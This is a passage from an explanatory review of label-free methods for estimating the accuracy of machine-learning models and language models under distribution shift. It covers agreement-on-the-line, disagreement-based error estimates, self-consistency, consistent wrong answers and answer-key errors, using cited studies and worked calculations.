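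The method worked well for tracking one model across many shifts. It estimated the accuracy of a single ResNet18 on every type and severity of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, using 29 other networks to form the pairs, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the true figures. The method can also use copies of one network saved at intervals during its training instead of separately trained networks. With these copies, the average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2. This helps people who train their own models, but a hospital that buys a finished classifier usually receives no earlier copies.

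The matching lines seem to be specific to neural networks. With random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other kinds of model, agreement often followed a line too, but with a different slope and intercept from accuracy. Baek and colleagues don't know why. The method therefore relies on a pattern seen on many datasets but not proven to hold on new ones.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

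Foundation models are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to a task, often with only brief further training, called fine-tuning. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model start from the same weights and don't move far from them, so they may well make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines whether such copies differ enough for the method to work.

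The researchers made the copies differ in one of three ways: they gave each copy a different random starting point for its head (the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer), showed each copy the same training examples in a different order, or trained each copy on a different random tenth of the examples. The next table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 15% on a true accuracy of 60% would be 9 percentage points.

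| What differed between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random head | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Order of examples | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Subset of examples | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

Only the random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With a different order or subset of examples, the agreements still lay on a straight line, but one close to the diagonal, where new agreement equals old agreement. The copies made the same errors on the new data, so their agreement hardly fell when their accuracy did. An estimate taken from the diagonal would equal the old accuracy.

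When Baek and colleagues trained networks from scratch for tens or hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data), the source of randomness made no such difference. Longer training presumably gives two runs more chance to diverge. Even with random heads, the errors were 12% to 15% on two of the four tests, so the method is weaker here than one might expect from the earlier results.

For language tasks, the two lines also matched when the researchers fine-tuned several different foundation models and compared them. This is more convenient for someone who can download models that others have already fine-tuned. Someone who only prompts a finished chat model has no head to reinitialize, and the main experiments don't cover that case.

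### When disagreement equals the error

The experiment with two random seeds described earlier produced an even simpler rule, which is to use the disagreement rate as the estimate of the error rate. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) gives figures, averaged over 100 networks, for a ResNet18 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between the two runs | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
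|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training images | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting weights | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the training images | 33.5 | 30.2 |

Disagreement was slightly above the error rate when the two networks were trained on different images, and about a tenth below it when they were trained on the same images.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the match to calibration. If the network is trained many times, the resulting networks can vote on the class of each image. The votes are calibrated if, among the images where a share q of the networks vote for a class, a share q belong to that class.

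On some images, 80% of the networks vote "cat" and 20% vote "dog". Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the votes are calibrated, 80% of these images are cats and 20% are dogs. A randomly chosen network is wrong on the cats 20% of the time and on the dogs 80% of the time, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The same calculation works for every split of the votes, so under calibration the disagreement rate equals the error rate over the whole test set.

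Now suppose only 60% of these images are cats. The votes haven't changed, so disagreement is still 32%, but the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 44%. When votes are overconfident, as they are here, disagreement underestimates the error rate.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between average disagreement and average error can't exceed a particular measure of miscalibration. In their experiments this limit was between 4 and 10 points, and the actual gaps were between 1 and 3. The theorem concerns averages over many training runs, and they acknowledge they can't fully explain why the disagreement between a single pair of networks is usually so close to the error.

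Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because the votes have to be calibrated on the data whose error we want to know, and checking that requires labels for those data. They also show that the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption, since the disagreement rate is the error rate predicted from the votes, and the theorem is that this prediction is correct if the votes are calibrated.

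The objection matters more because calibration varies between datasets, as Kirsch and Gal found. Groups of networks were worse calibrated where their members disagreed more, even on data from the training source. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a user most needs it. Jiang and colleagues accept the circularity, and suggest that people can probably assume calibration when the test data come from the training source.

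Their own results under distribution shift are mixed. They trained networks on one of the four image styles in PACS and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the error rate except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Someone with only the unlabelled images could not have been sure which cases would fail.

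This objection doesn't apply directly to agreement on the line, which doesn't require calibrated votes or models of the same design. But a similar objection does, because the method requires the agreement and accuracy lines to coincide on the new data, and checking that also requires labels.

### One model and its variants

Jiang and colleagues' theorem covers any source of randomness, so we can apply it to self-agreement by choosing the variant at random instead of the training run. The votes on an image are then the model's answers to its variants. If these votes are calibrated, the rate at which the answers to two randomly chosen variants disagree equals the model's average error rate over the variants.

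Calibration here would require every answer that never changes to be right. In the option-order results from *Maya a1*, the base model was right on only 78.6% of the questions where its answer didn't flip, so on those questions the disagreement rate is zero but the error rate is 21.4%. For the overall rates to match, disagreement on the remaining questions would have to exceed the error rate by a wide margin, and there is no reason to expect the two gaps to cancel.

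The results for separately trained networks suggest why self-agreement does worse. Two networks trained on different images disagreed slightly more often than they erred, and two trained on the same images disagreed slightly less often. Fine-tuned copies that started from the same weights agreed far too much on new data. Self-agreement compares answers that have even more in common, since they all come from the same weights.

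One could still try the line method with self-agreement by measuring each model's self-agreement on the old and new data, fitting a line to those points, and applying it to the models' old accuracy. No published test of this seems to exist. This method would probably overestimate accuracy on the new data, because self-agreement is likely to fall less than accuracy does. In the example with a slope of 0.9, suppose the intercept were −0.1 for self-agreement but still −0.5 for accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy on the old data would get an estimate of 85% for the new data, where its true accuracy would be 74%.

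A regression on reference sets suits self-agreement better. Self-agreement and accuracy don't have to fall at the same rate, because the regression uses labels to estimate how fast each one falls. If 10% of answers are repeated errors on every reference set and on the new data, the regression accounts for them. Its estimate is wrong when that share changes, as it did with the mark on the X-rays.

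*ODP-Bench* comes closest to a direct comparison. It tests both neighbourhood invariance, which uses one model's predictions on altered images, and agreement on the line, which uses agreement between models, but it compares only how well they rank models. Agreement on the line gave the higher rank correlation on 21 of 27 image sets, often by a little and sometimes by a lot.

| Test set | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement on the line |
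|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| PACS | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| FMoW | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| RxRx1 | −0.54 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert | −0.79 | −0.53 |

Part of the advantage of agreement on the line probably comes from starting with each model's accuracy on the old labelled data, which neighbourhood invariance doesn't use. A fairer comparison would give both methods that information. The advantage doesn't hold on ImageNet-A, where many networks probably share the mistakes of the ResNet-50 used to select the photographs.

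Camelyon17 also shows that a fairly small average error doesn't guarantee a good ranking. In Baek and colleagues' comparison, ALine-D had the smallest error of all the methods on this dataset, but in Yu and colleagues' collection of models, agreement on the line ranked the models backwards.

### Shortcuts that many models share

Shortcuts come from spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but not in general, such as cats being mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets, three of which contained such a correlation.

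In their setup, 90% of the training images came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the new test data contained equal numbers of each. So

old accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy,

new accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy.

Suppose one model is right on 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority. Its old accuracy is 91.5% and its new accuracy is 77.5%. Another model relies more on the background and is right on 97% of the majority and 50% of the minority. Its old accuracy is higher, at 92.3%, but its new accuracy is lower, at 73.5%. Liang and colleagues found that, over one range, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority, while beyond that range both accuracies rose together. Plotting the two accuracies against each other gave a curve instead of a straight line.

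On the three datasets without a shortcut, the probit scale straightened the curve, and agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly. On the three with a shortcut, the relationship stayed curved on the probit scale, and agreement was consistently higher than accuracy, so using it to predict accuracy would have given overestimates. Liang and colleagues attribute this to different models learning the same shortcut to varying degrees and so agreeing on the same wrong answers, such as calling an indoor dog a cat.

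They also varied the strength of the shortcut. The task was to separate things that fly from things that don't, using pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars. The training set always had 10,000 images, 6,000 of them vehicles, but in some versions nearly all the flying things were of one kind. The stronger the shortcut, the more curved the relationship became. This is good evidence that the shortcut causes the curvature, since the number of images and the sizes of the groups stayed fixed. The results for agreement appear only as smoothed curves, so they show the direction of the error better than its size.

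The same mechanism should affect self-agreement at least as much, as in the earlier example of the husky in the snow. In *ODP-Bench*, neither agreement on the line nor neighbourhood invariance ranked models well on the datasets with the strongest shortcuts. On faces of blond men, their rank correlations were 0.16 and 0.03, respectively.

Accuracy seems much easier to estimate when the shift changes only the images. On NICO++, where objects appear against unfamiliar backgrounds, nine of the ten scores in *ODP-Bench* had a rank correlation above 0.7. Yu and colleagues suggest that this shift mostly changes how the pictures look and has little effect on which label goes with which picture.

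Old accuracy can mislead for other reasons. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the usual relationship, so that models that are more accurate on the old data are less accurate on the new. They prove a version of this for linear classifiers and demonstrate it on real datasets. On Camelyon17 the relationship is weak. Models with the same accuracy on slides from the original hospitals differ widely on slides from the new one, and old accuracy explains only about a quarter of the variation in new accuracy (R squared 0.26).

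### Failures that show without labels

A user could detect the Camelyon17 failure without labels by plotting the agreements. Their R squared was 0.23, against more than 0.97 on the six datasets where the line worked, so the points would be visibly scattered and the user would know not to trust the estimate. Baek and colleagues count this check as the main advantage of their method over confidence-based ones, which give no comparable warning. The plot also helps with choosing a model. If the agreements fall on a rising line, accuracy probably does too, and the model with the highest accuracy on the old data is a sensible choice.

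A strong shortcut may also be visible in the agreements. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the agreements followed a separate curve above the accuracy curve. The bend is obvious with 500 models, but with five models of similar quality, it would be easy to mistake a short piece of the curve for a straight line.

A straight line in the plot doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement had an R squared of 0.996, but the estimates were still about 4 points off. The problem was more serious for the foundation models, where copies that differed only in the order of their training examples produced a strong linear fit but an average error of 37% on the corrupted images. A line near the diagonal could mean that the shift is harmless or that the models all fail together, and unlabelled data can't distinguish the two. As with self-agreement, the method also can't detect a change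 in what counts as the correct answer.

A regression on self-agreement gives the user less to check. The user can see whether self-agreement on the new data falls outside the range of the reference sets, in which case the regression is extrapolating. If it falls inside that range, the unlabelled data can't show whether the old relationship still holds, and the reliable way to find out is to label a random sample. With 100 labelled scans, the standard error is about four points, which is too large to confirm an estimate of 74% but small enough that the sample would usually reveal an estimate 20 points too high.

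## Wrong answers that survive every transformation

A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats across all variants. Any rule for converting self-agreement into accuracy depends on how common these errors are, which can't be measured without labels.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova used labels to count the wrong answers that survive every transformation. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Three of the sets are multiple-choice. Two are modeled on different levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, and one is modeled on an exam on reading price charts. In the fourth set, FinQA, the model must calculate figures from companies' financial tables.

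The experiment used up to ten kinds of change to the questions, with three variants of each. The ten kinds were reordering the options, relabelling them, rewording the wrong ones, paraphrasing the question, translating it, negating it, swapping symmetric conditions, adding true background facts, adding irrelevant text, and asking again with different reasoning prompts. An observation is one question under one kind of change in one run. It counts as consistent if the original answer and the three variant answers score at least 0.8 on the entropy measure.

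| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8 |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7 |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7 |

The paper's main result is that 60% of the errors are consistent. This is lower than the roughly 90% expected if consistency had nothing to do with correctness, since 90% of all observations are consistent. An inconsistent answer is almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one.

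The 60% of wrong answers that survive every transformation matter most to someone who wants a list of safe answers. Rejecting every inconsistent answer cuts the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it removes 1,577 right answers along with 801 wrong ones and leaves the other 1,213 wrong answers on the list.

### How much the scoring explains

Zhang and colleagues also report that all the answers were identical in 77.7% of the consistent errors, which they take as evidence that the errors are a stable property of the models. The figure was 100% for changes to the order of the options, their labels or the wording of the wrong options.

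Like the stability across thresholds, this follows largely from how the score is defined. Four multiple-choice answers can score above 0.6 only if they all match, so the answers in a consistent multiple-choice error must be identical.

The paper's counts support this explanation. The three multiple-choice sets produced 248, 317 and 377 consistent errors. The total is 942, which is also the number of consistent errors with identical answers. So it seems every consistent error on multiple choice had identical answers, and none of the 271 on FinQA did. FinQA must use a different score, perhaps one that treats 12.5% and 12.50% as equivalent but not identical. The 77.7% is then the proportion of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't measure how persistent the errors are.

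The 60% figure also depends on the number of variants and the agreement threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, which counts a three-to-one split as consistent, consistent errors make up 7.2% of all observations, or about 83% of the errors. With more than three variants, some of the 1,213 consistent errors would probably have been inconsistent.

Each of these observations covers only three variants of one kind of transformation, so none shows that an error survives every transformation. A model might repeat a wrong answer in every order of the options but change it when the question is paraphrased. The researchers applied several kinds of transformation to the same questions, so they could have counted the errors that survived all of them, but the paper doesn't report that number.

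Negation isn't an irrelevant transformation, and its results are odd. Consistent errors made up 6.3% of GPT-5.5's observations under negation but only 0.2% of Claude's. However, negation accounts for only 42 of the 1,213 consistent errors, and leaving it out could lower the 60% by less than a point.

A more serious problem is that the 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, about 29 per question. A model that gets a question wrong in one observation will often get it wrong in many of the others. About 70 questions, if answered wrong every time, would produce all 2,014 errors. With 70 independent errors, the standard error of the 60% would be about six percentage points, compared with one point for 2,014. The paper's significance tests treat the observations as independent, so they greatly overstate the certainty of the results.

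### Two mismatches that nearly cancel

In these data, the share of consistent observations is 89.7% and accuracy is 91.3%. Someone who used the first as an estimate of the second would be off by only 1.6 points, which seems remarkable when most of the errors are consistent. The reason is that

consistent share − accuracy = consistent and wrong − inconsistent and right.

Consistent right answers count towards both the consistent share and accuracy, so they cancel when accuracy is subtracted from the consistent share. This leaves the consistent wrong answers (1,213, or 5.2%) minus the inconsistent right answers (1,577, or 6.8%), a difference of −1.6 points. The estimate counts the first group as right and the second as wrong, and these errors nearly cancel.

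Consistent errors and inconsistent right answers don't necessarily cancel out. Consistent errors depend on what the model firmly gets wrong, while inconsistent right answers depend on how easily a change in a question's form can disturb what the model gets right. Testing more variants also lowers the estimate without changing accuracy on the original questions.

The balance between consistent wrong answers and inconsistent right ones probably varies even among the four financial sets. Accuracy was between 91% and 92% on all of them, but the share of observations that were consistent and wrong ranged from 3.8% on the easier CFA questions to 7.5% on FinQA. If 6.8% of observations on each set were inconsistent and right, the estimate would be 3 points too low on the easier CFA questions and slightly too high on FinQA.

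Ding (2026) shows in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that the balance can fail much more badly on harder questions. In this study, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family at a temperature of 1, for 265,000 answers in total. They repeated each question unchanged, so the main results concern resampling, not irrelevant transformations. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

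Across questions, the Spearman correlation between the modal share and whether the most frequent answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model. We would expect this because two wrong answers are much more likely to coincide on GPQA, where each question has three wrong options, than on AIME, where there are a thousand possible answers.

GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation, on GPQA. Ding calls GPT-4.1 the study's frontier model, though much stronger models have since appeared. On 77% of questions, at least 80% of its 50 answers agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Its overall error rate was 52%, so accepting only the high-agreement answers would hardly have reduced its errors.

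The next table shows the formula applied to these results. "Consistent" means that at least 80% of the repeated answers agreed. The first row gives the financial results for comparison.

| Model and questions | Consistent (%) | Accuracy (%) | Consistent and wrong (%) | Inconsistent and right (%) | Consistent share minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, financial | 89.7 | 91.3 | 5.2 | 6.8 | −1.6 |
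| GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, GPQA | 59 | 58 | 17 | 16 | +1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA | 62 | 52 | 22 | 12 | +10 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPQA | 50 | 40 | 25 | 15 | +10 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 77 | 48 | 37 | 8 | +29 |

For GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, the consistent share is within a point of accuracy, even though 28% of the consistent answers are wrong. For GPT-4.1, it is 29 points higher than accuracy. A user without labels sees only the consistent share and can't tell from it which of these cases applies. On GPQA, ranking by consistent share would also put GPT-4.1 first of the four, when it was third in accuracy.

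Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 of the GPQA questions, with ten answers per question. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with high agreement on 88% of questions, but it was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but slightly more accurate (63% against 58%), a difference of only two or three questions.

Irrelevant transformations would probably expose some of these errors. When Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new orders, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was the same option in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's was the same on 35%.

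The size of this effect is doubtful, however. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after reordering, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues found that shuffling lowered accuracy by only one or two points in the models described earlier. With 48 questions, the drop could be partly due to chance. A mistake in converting letters back to options could also produce a drop like this.

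### Consistent errors in larger models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked how consistent errors change as models grow. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, on trivia and science questions that the models answered in their own words. This study also tested consistency by resampling. For each question, the researchers took the model's answer without random sampling, then drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as consistent if all 15 meant the same thing as the first.

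Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes consistent errors on 15% of questions and inconsistent ones on 35%, while a large model makes consistent errors on 15% and inconsistent ones on 5%. The large model is far more accurate, but 75% of its errors are consistent, compared with 30% of the small model's. Disagreement would reveal a smaller fraction of the large model's errors, and a rule fitted to small models could overestimate the large model's accuracy.

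The total can stay stable even if the questions that models get wrong change with model size. A larger model might learn the right answers to some questions but consistently give the same wrong answers to others that a smaller model answered erratically. Larger models may also put more probability on their most likely answer, which would make 15 matching samples more likely whether or not the answer is right. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether the trend also holds for paraphrased questions, where a model that concentrates its probability on one answer can still change its answer.

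The researchers also tested how well existing methods separate errors from right answers. A method that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. The low score on consistent errors is almost true by definition, because the researchers had selected errors whose answers didn't vary. Methods without repeated sampling also did badly, which is more worrying. The average probability of the words in an answer had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on consistent errors, and asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.53 to 0.75.

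### Why models repeat wrong answers

The simplest explanation is that the model learned misconceptions from its training data. Tan and colleagues suggest this but do not test it. If it is right, models trained on mostly the same text should make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

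Models could also agree on a wrong answer without having read the same false claim, because question writers usually try to make at least one wrong option tempting. Faulty answer keys would also make models appear to share errors, since good models will tend to agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, questions with faulty keys make up a growing share of their apparent errors, which could help explain why accurate models seem to share more mistakes.

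Stable shortcuts are another cause. Ding found direct evidence of one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each chose option D only about 15% of the time, both in the original order and after shuffling. Reordering the options exposes this shortcut, but not others, such as the preference for the longest option described earlier. Zhang and colleagues didn't test for shortcuts of that kind, so we don't know how many of the consistent errors in their study came from such shortcuts.

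A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions the model had the knowledge to answer, and found that models gave 9% to 43% of them with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes the same kind of error, which persisted when the researchers varied the prompt. Ignorance or a false belief can't fully explain these cases. Paraphrasing the question might still eliminate some of these errors, since Faghih and colleagues found that models often answer at least one version of a question correctly.

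### Errors in the answer key

Some consistent errors may come from faulty questions or answer keys rather than from the model. Zhang and colleagues describe their exam questions as professionally validated, with unambiguous answers. But Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues (2026), who compiled the questions, call them "CFA-like" in *FINESSE-Bench*. They gathered the questions from public websites and training materials, did not fully record where each one came from, and checked them by hand for basic correctness.

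The evidence about FinQA is better. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, rechecked 795 questions from CodeFinQA, which was built from FinQA. They corrected the answers to 55 of them (6.9%) and reworded another 58 that were ambiguous. If FinQA's answer key has the same error rate, a perfect model would be marked consistently wrong on about 7% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues found consistent errors in 7.5% of their FinQA observations, so mistakes in the key could account for nearly all of them.

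*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) suggests a smaller effect. It reviewed 100 FinQA errors and attributed only 7 to a wrong, incomplete or ambiguous question or answer. Most of the others were mistakes in reasoning. If the model it tested was wrong on, say, 30% of questions, faulty items caused errors on about 2% of all questions, which would explain only about a quarter of the consistent errors on FinQA. The true figure could easily lie between these two estimates.

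Ding also noticed doubtful items in GPQA. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models all got the same six of 46 questions wrong, and on one of these every model chose D while the answer key lists B. This could be a shared misconception or a mistake in the key, and only an expert reading the question can tell. If the key is wrong, self-agreement hasn't failed on that question, and each model's measured accuracy is too low.

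### Asking a second model

Taking a majority vote over repeated or reworded versions of a question can't correct a consistent error. When Faghih and colleagues used the majority result over paraphrases, GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, went from 38.3% to 38.4%. A second model might correctly answer some of the questions that the first one consistently gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues are pessimistic about this remedy. On the 4,264 observations that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had in common, about 45 shared errors would be expected if the models erred independently. They shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times that number. But these numbers don't seem comparable, because the 45 appears to cover shared errors of every kind, and the models had 282 of those, 6.3 times the expected number. If each model made consistent errors at the overall rate of 5.2%, only about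 12 shared consistent errors would be expected by chance, so 159 is roughly 13 times the expected number.

Some questions are harder than others, so it isn't surprising that two models share more errors than independence predicts. How many errors the second model would expose matters more to a user. Independence predicts 45 shared errors, which implies that each model was wrong on about 440 of the common observations if they were about equally accurate. The 282 shared errors are then 64% of each model's total. The second model was right on the other 36%, so its disagreement would have exposed those errors. It would also have exposed shared errors where the two models chose different wrong answers, which the paper doesn't count. The paper's conclusion that combining models does not detect consistent errors is therefore too strong.

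Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a consistent error. Several differences could explain the gap. Free-form answers leave more ways to be wrong, Llama was five times as large as Qwen, and both are far weaker than the models in the financial study. Given what Kim and colleagues found about accurate models, I expect the overlap among today's best models to be closer to the financial study's result.

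Using a second model as a judge can also give a wrong accuracy estimate. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions and we mark its answers against those of a judge model that is right on 90%. Both are wrong on 8% of the questions, and on 60% of those they give the same wrong answer. They are both right on 78% and agree on a wrong answer on 4.8%, so the model scores 82.8%, which is 2.8 points too high. If the two models swap roles, their agreement is the same, so the better model also scores 82.8%, which is 7.2 points too low. Kim and colleagues found that, in practice, judge models overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones. They advise calibrating each pair of model and judge on labelled data.

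A second model seems more useful for finding errors than for counting them. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test of software translation in which a wrong result went unnoticed until a second model, tried only to save money, gave a different one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a check that needs less computation because the second model doesn't have to write its own answer. The check measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer.

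A second model can help more when labels from another dataset are available. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise errors from a model's internal signals. They trained it on labelled trivia questions and tested it on science questions, and vice versa. On consistent errors, its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.79. Adding the internal signals of a second model as it read the same answer raised this to between 0.79 and 0.88. This method requires access to the internal signals of both models, which users of most commercial models don't have.

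### Labelling a small sample

Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample before trusting consistency in a new field. The sample can be smaller when more of the consistent answers are wrong. If 48% are wrong, as for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 20 labels will almost certainly reveal the problem. If 5.8% are wrong, a sample of 100 consistent answers will contain about six errors on average, but could easily contain three or nine.

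Once a user has labels, self-agreement improves the accuracy estimate only a little. At the error rates in the financial study, labelling 200 randomly chosen answers, each to a different question, gives a standard error of 2.0 points. If the user knows which answers are consistent, they can label more of the inconsistent ones, where errors are common, and then weight the two groups by their true sizes. The best split is about 163 consistent answers and 37 inconsistent ones, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. Random labelling would need 237 answers to match that, so self-agreement saves the user about 37 labels.

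The labels also have to be right. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a human baseline of 82.8% accuracy for its questions about company reports, which is lower than the accuracy of many models one might want to check. The researchers had two people answer 46 of the questions independently and settled their disagreements by rereading the reports. They also reviewed every model answer marked wrong in a trial run and corrected the key where it was wrong. That review finds errors in the key that lowered a model's score, but it misses errors that raised the score because the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. Rechecking a random sample of the answers marked right would show how common these missed errors are.

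## When a model is made consistent on purpose

The correlations in the earlier sections come mostly from models whose consistency nobody had deliberately changed. But sensitivity to option order is a well-known weakness of language models, and developers can reduce it in several ways. If one of these methods halves a model's flip rate, does the model also make fewer errors?

### One line and several ways of answering

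Hanna and Feng had the same four models answer the same questions in several ways. The simplest is direct answering, where the model sees the question and its options and replies with a letter. Each model took two tests this way, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which gives eight pairs of flip rate and error rate. The pairs range from GPT-4.1 mini on ARC-Challenge, which flipped on 6.1% of questions and got 4.2% wrong, to Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, which flipped on 54.7% and got 40.9% wrong.

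Hanna and Feng don't fit a line to these results, but simple arithmetic on their figures gives

error rate ≈ 0.76 × flip rate,

with a correlation of 0.99 and an intercept of almost exactly zero. The line misses the measured error rate by 1.1 points on average and by 2.7 at most. Anyone who saw only these eight results could reasonably conclude that the flip rate is a good guide to accuracy.

The next table shows the same line applied to GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU when the model answers in other ways. In two-stage prompting, the model first answers without seeing the options, then picks the option closest to its answer.

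| How GPT-4.1 mini answered | Flip rate (%) | Error rate (%) | Error rate from the line (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 20.3 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning, then letter | 13.1 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage | 12.6 | 18.4 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage with reasoning | 11.0 | 14.2 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Two-stage, matched by a similarity program | 0 | 53.3 | 0 | 53.3 |

Reasoning before answering cut the flip rate and the error rate by about seven points each, and the result is within a point of the line. Two-stage prompting cut the flip rate by slightly more but did not make the model more accurate, so the line predicts about half as many errors as the model made.

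GPT-4.1 mini was already 2.7 points above the line when it answered directly, but that accounts for less than a third of the gap. Based on the line, the drop in flips should have raised accuracy by 5.8 points. The measured change was −0.3 points (95% confidence interval: −2.4 to 1.8).

Part of the drop in flips is built into the method. The first-stage prompt doesn't include the options, so their order can affect only the second stage, and Hanna and Feng reran only that stage for the other rotations. The model's free-text answer is therefore the same across rotations, whether it is right or wrong. Compared with direct answering, two-stage prompting turned 73 right answers into wrong ones and 70 wrong answers into right ones, a net increase of three errors.

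The last row is the extreme case, in which a program compares the free-text answer with each option, looking first for matching text and then for similar meaning. The order of the options doesn't affect this comparison, so the flip rate is zero by construction, yet the model got more than half the questions wrong. The program found no option similar enough to choose for 155 of the 1,140 questions, and only 54% of its choices on the rest were right. The same program made errors on only 16.6% of questions when GPT-4.1 mini had seen the options before writing its answer. The matching seems to fail because an answer written without seeing the options often uses different words from all of them.

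Accuracy can also change while the flip rate stays about the same. Reasoning raised Llama's accuracy by more than six points on each test, but its flip rate changed by less than two points, a difference that could be due to chance. The line therefore overestimates Llama's error rate by 6.3 points on MMLU and 7.5 on ARC-Challenge.

Many of Llama's flips after reasoning may have had little to do with the order of the options. Hanna and Feng asked Llama 100 of the MMLU questions four times each without changing anything. With reasoning, it gave the same answer every time on 73 of them, compared with 90 when it answered directly. They set the temperature to zero, but a hosted model isn't always deterministic, and small differences are probably more likely to grow over a long chain of reasoning. Reasoning also nearly removed Llama's preference for certain positions. The standard deviation of its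 accuracy across the four positions of the correct option fell from 5.6 points to 0.8.

Eight results from four small models are weak evidence for any fitted line. They also aren't independent, because every model did better on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU, and Llama was the weakest model on both. Leaving Llama out lowers the correlation only to 0.98 and changes the two-stage prediction from 9.7% to 9.5%, so the main example doesn't depend on that model. The line roughly held on ARC-Challenge, where two-stage prompting made Qwen and Llama flip more often and make more errors, and all four models stayed within 2.5 points of the line.

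### Common causes

Flip rates and error rates are correlated because a model's ability and a question's difficulty affect both. Making a model more consistent therefore doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Similarly, children with larger shoes tend to read better because they are older, but giving a child larger shoes wouldn't improve their reading.

Changing how a model answers can alter its flip rate without adding any knowledge. If a model switches between two wrong options, making it choose the same one every time lowers its flip rate but doesn't change its accuracy. Reasoning presumably kept GPT-4.1 mini near the line because it helped the model work out the answers, which reduces both errors and flips.

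### Invariance by design

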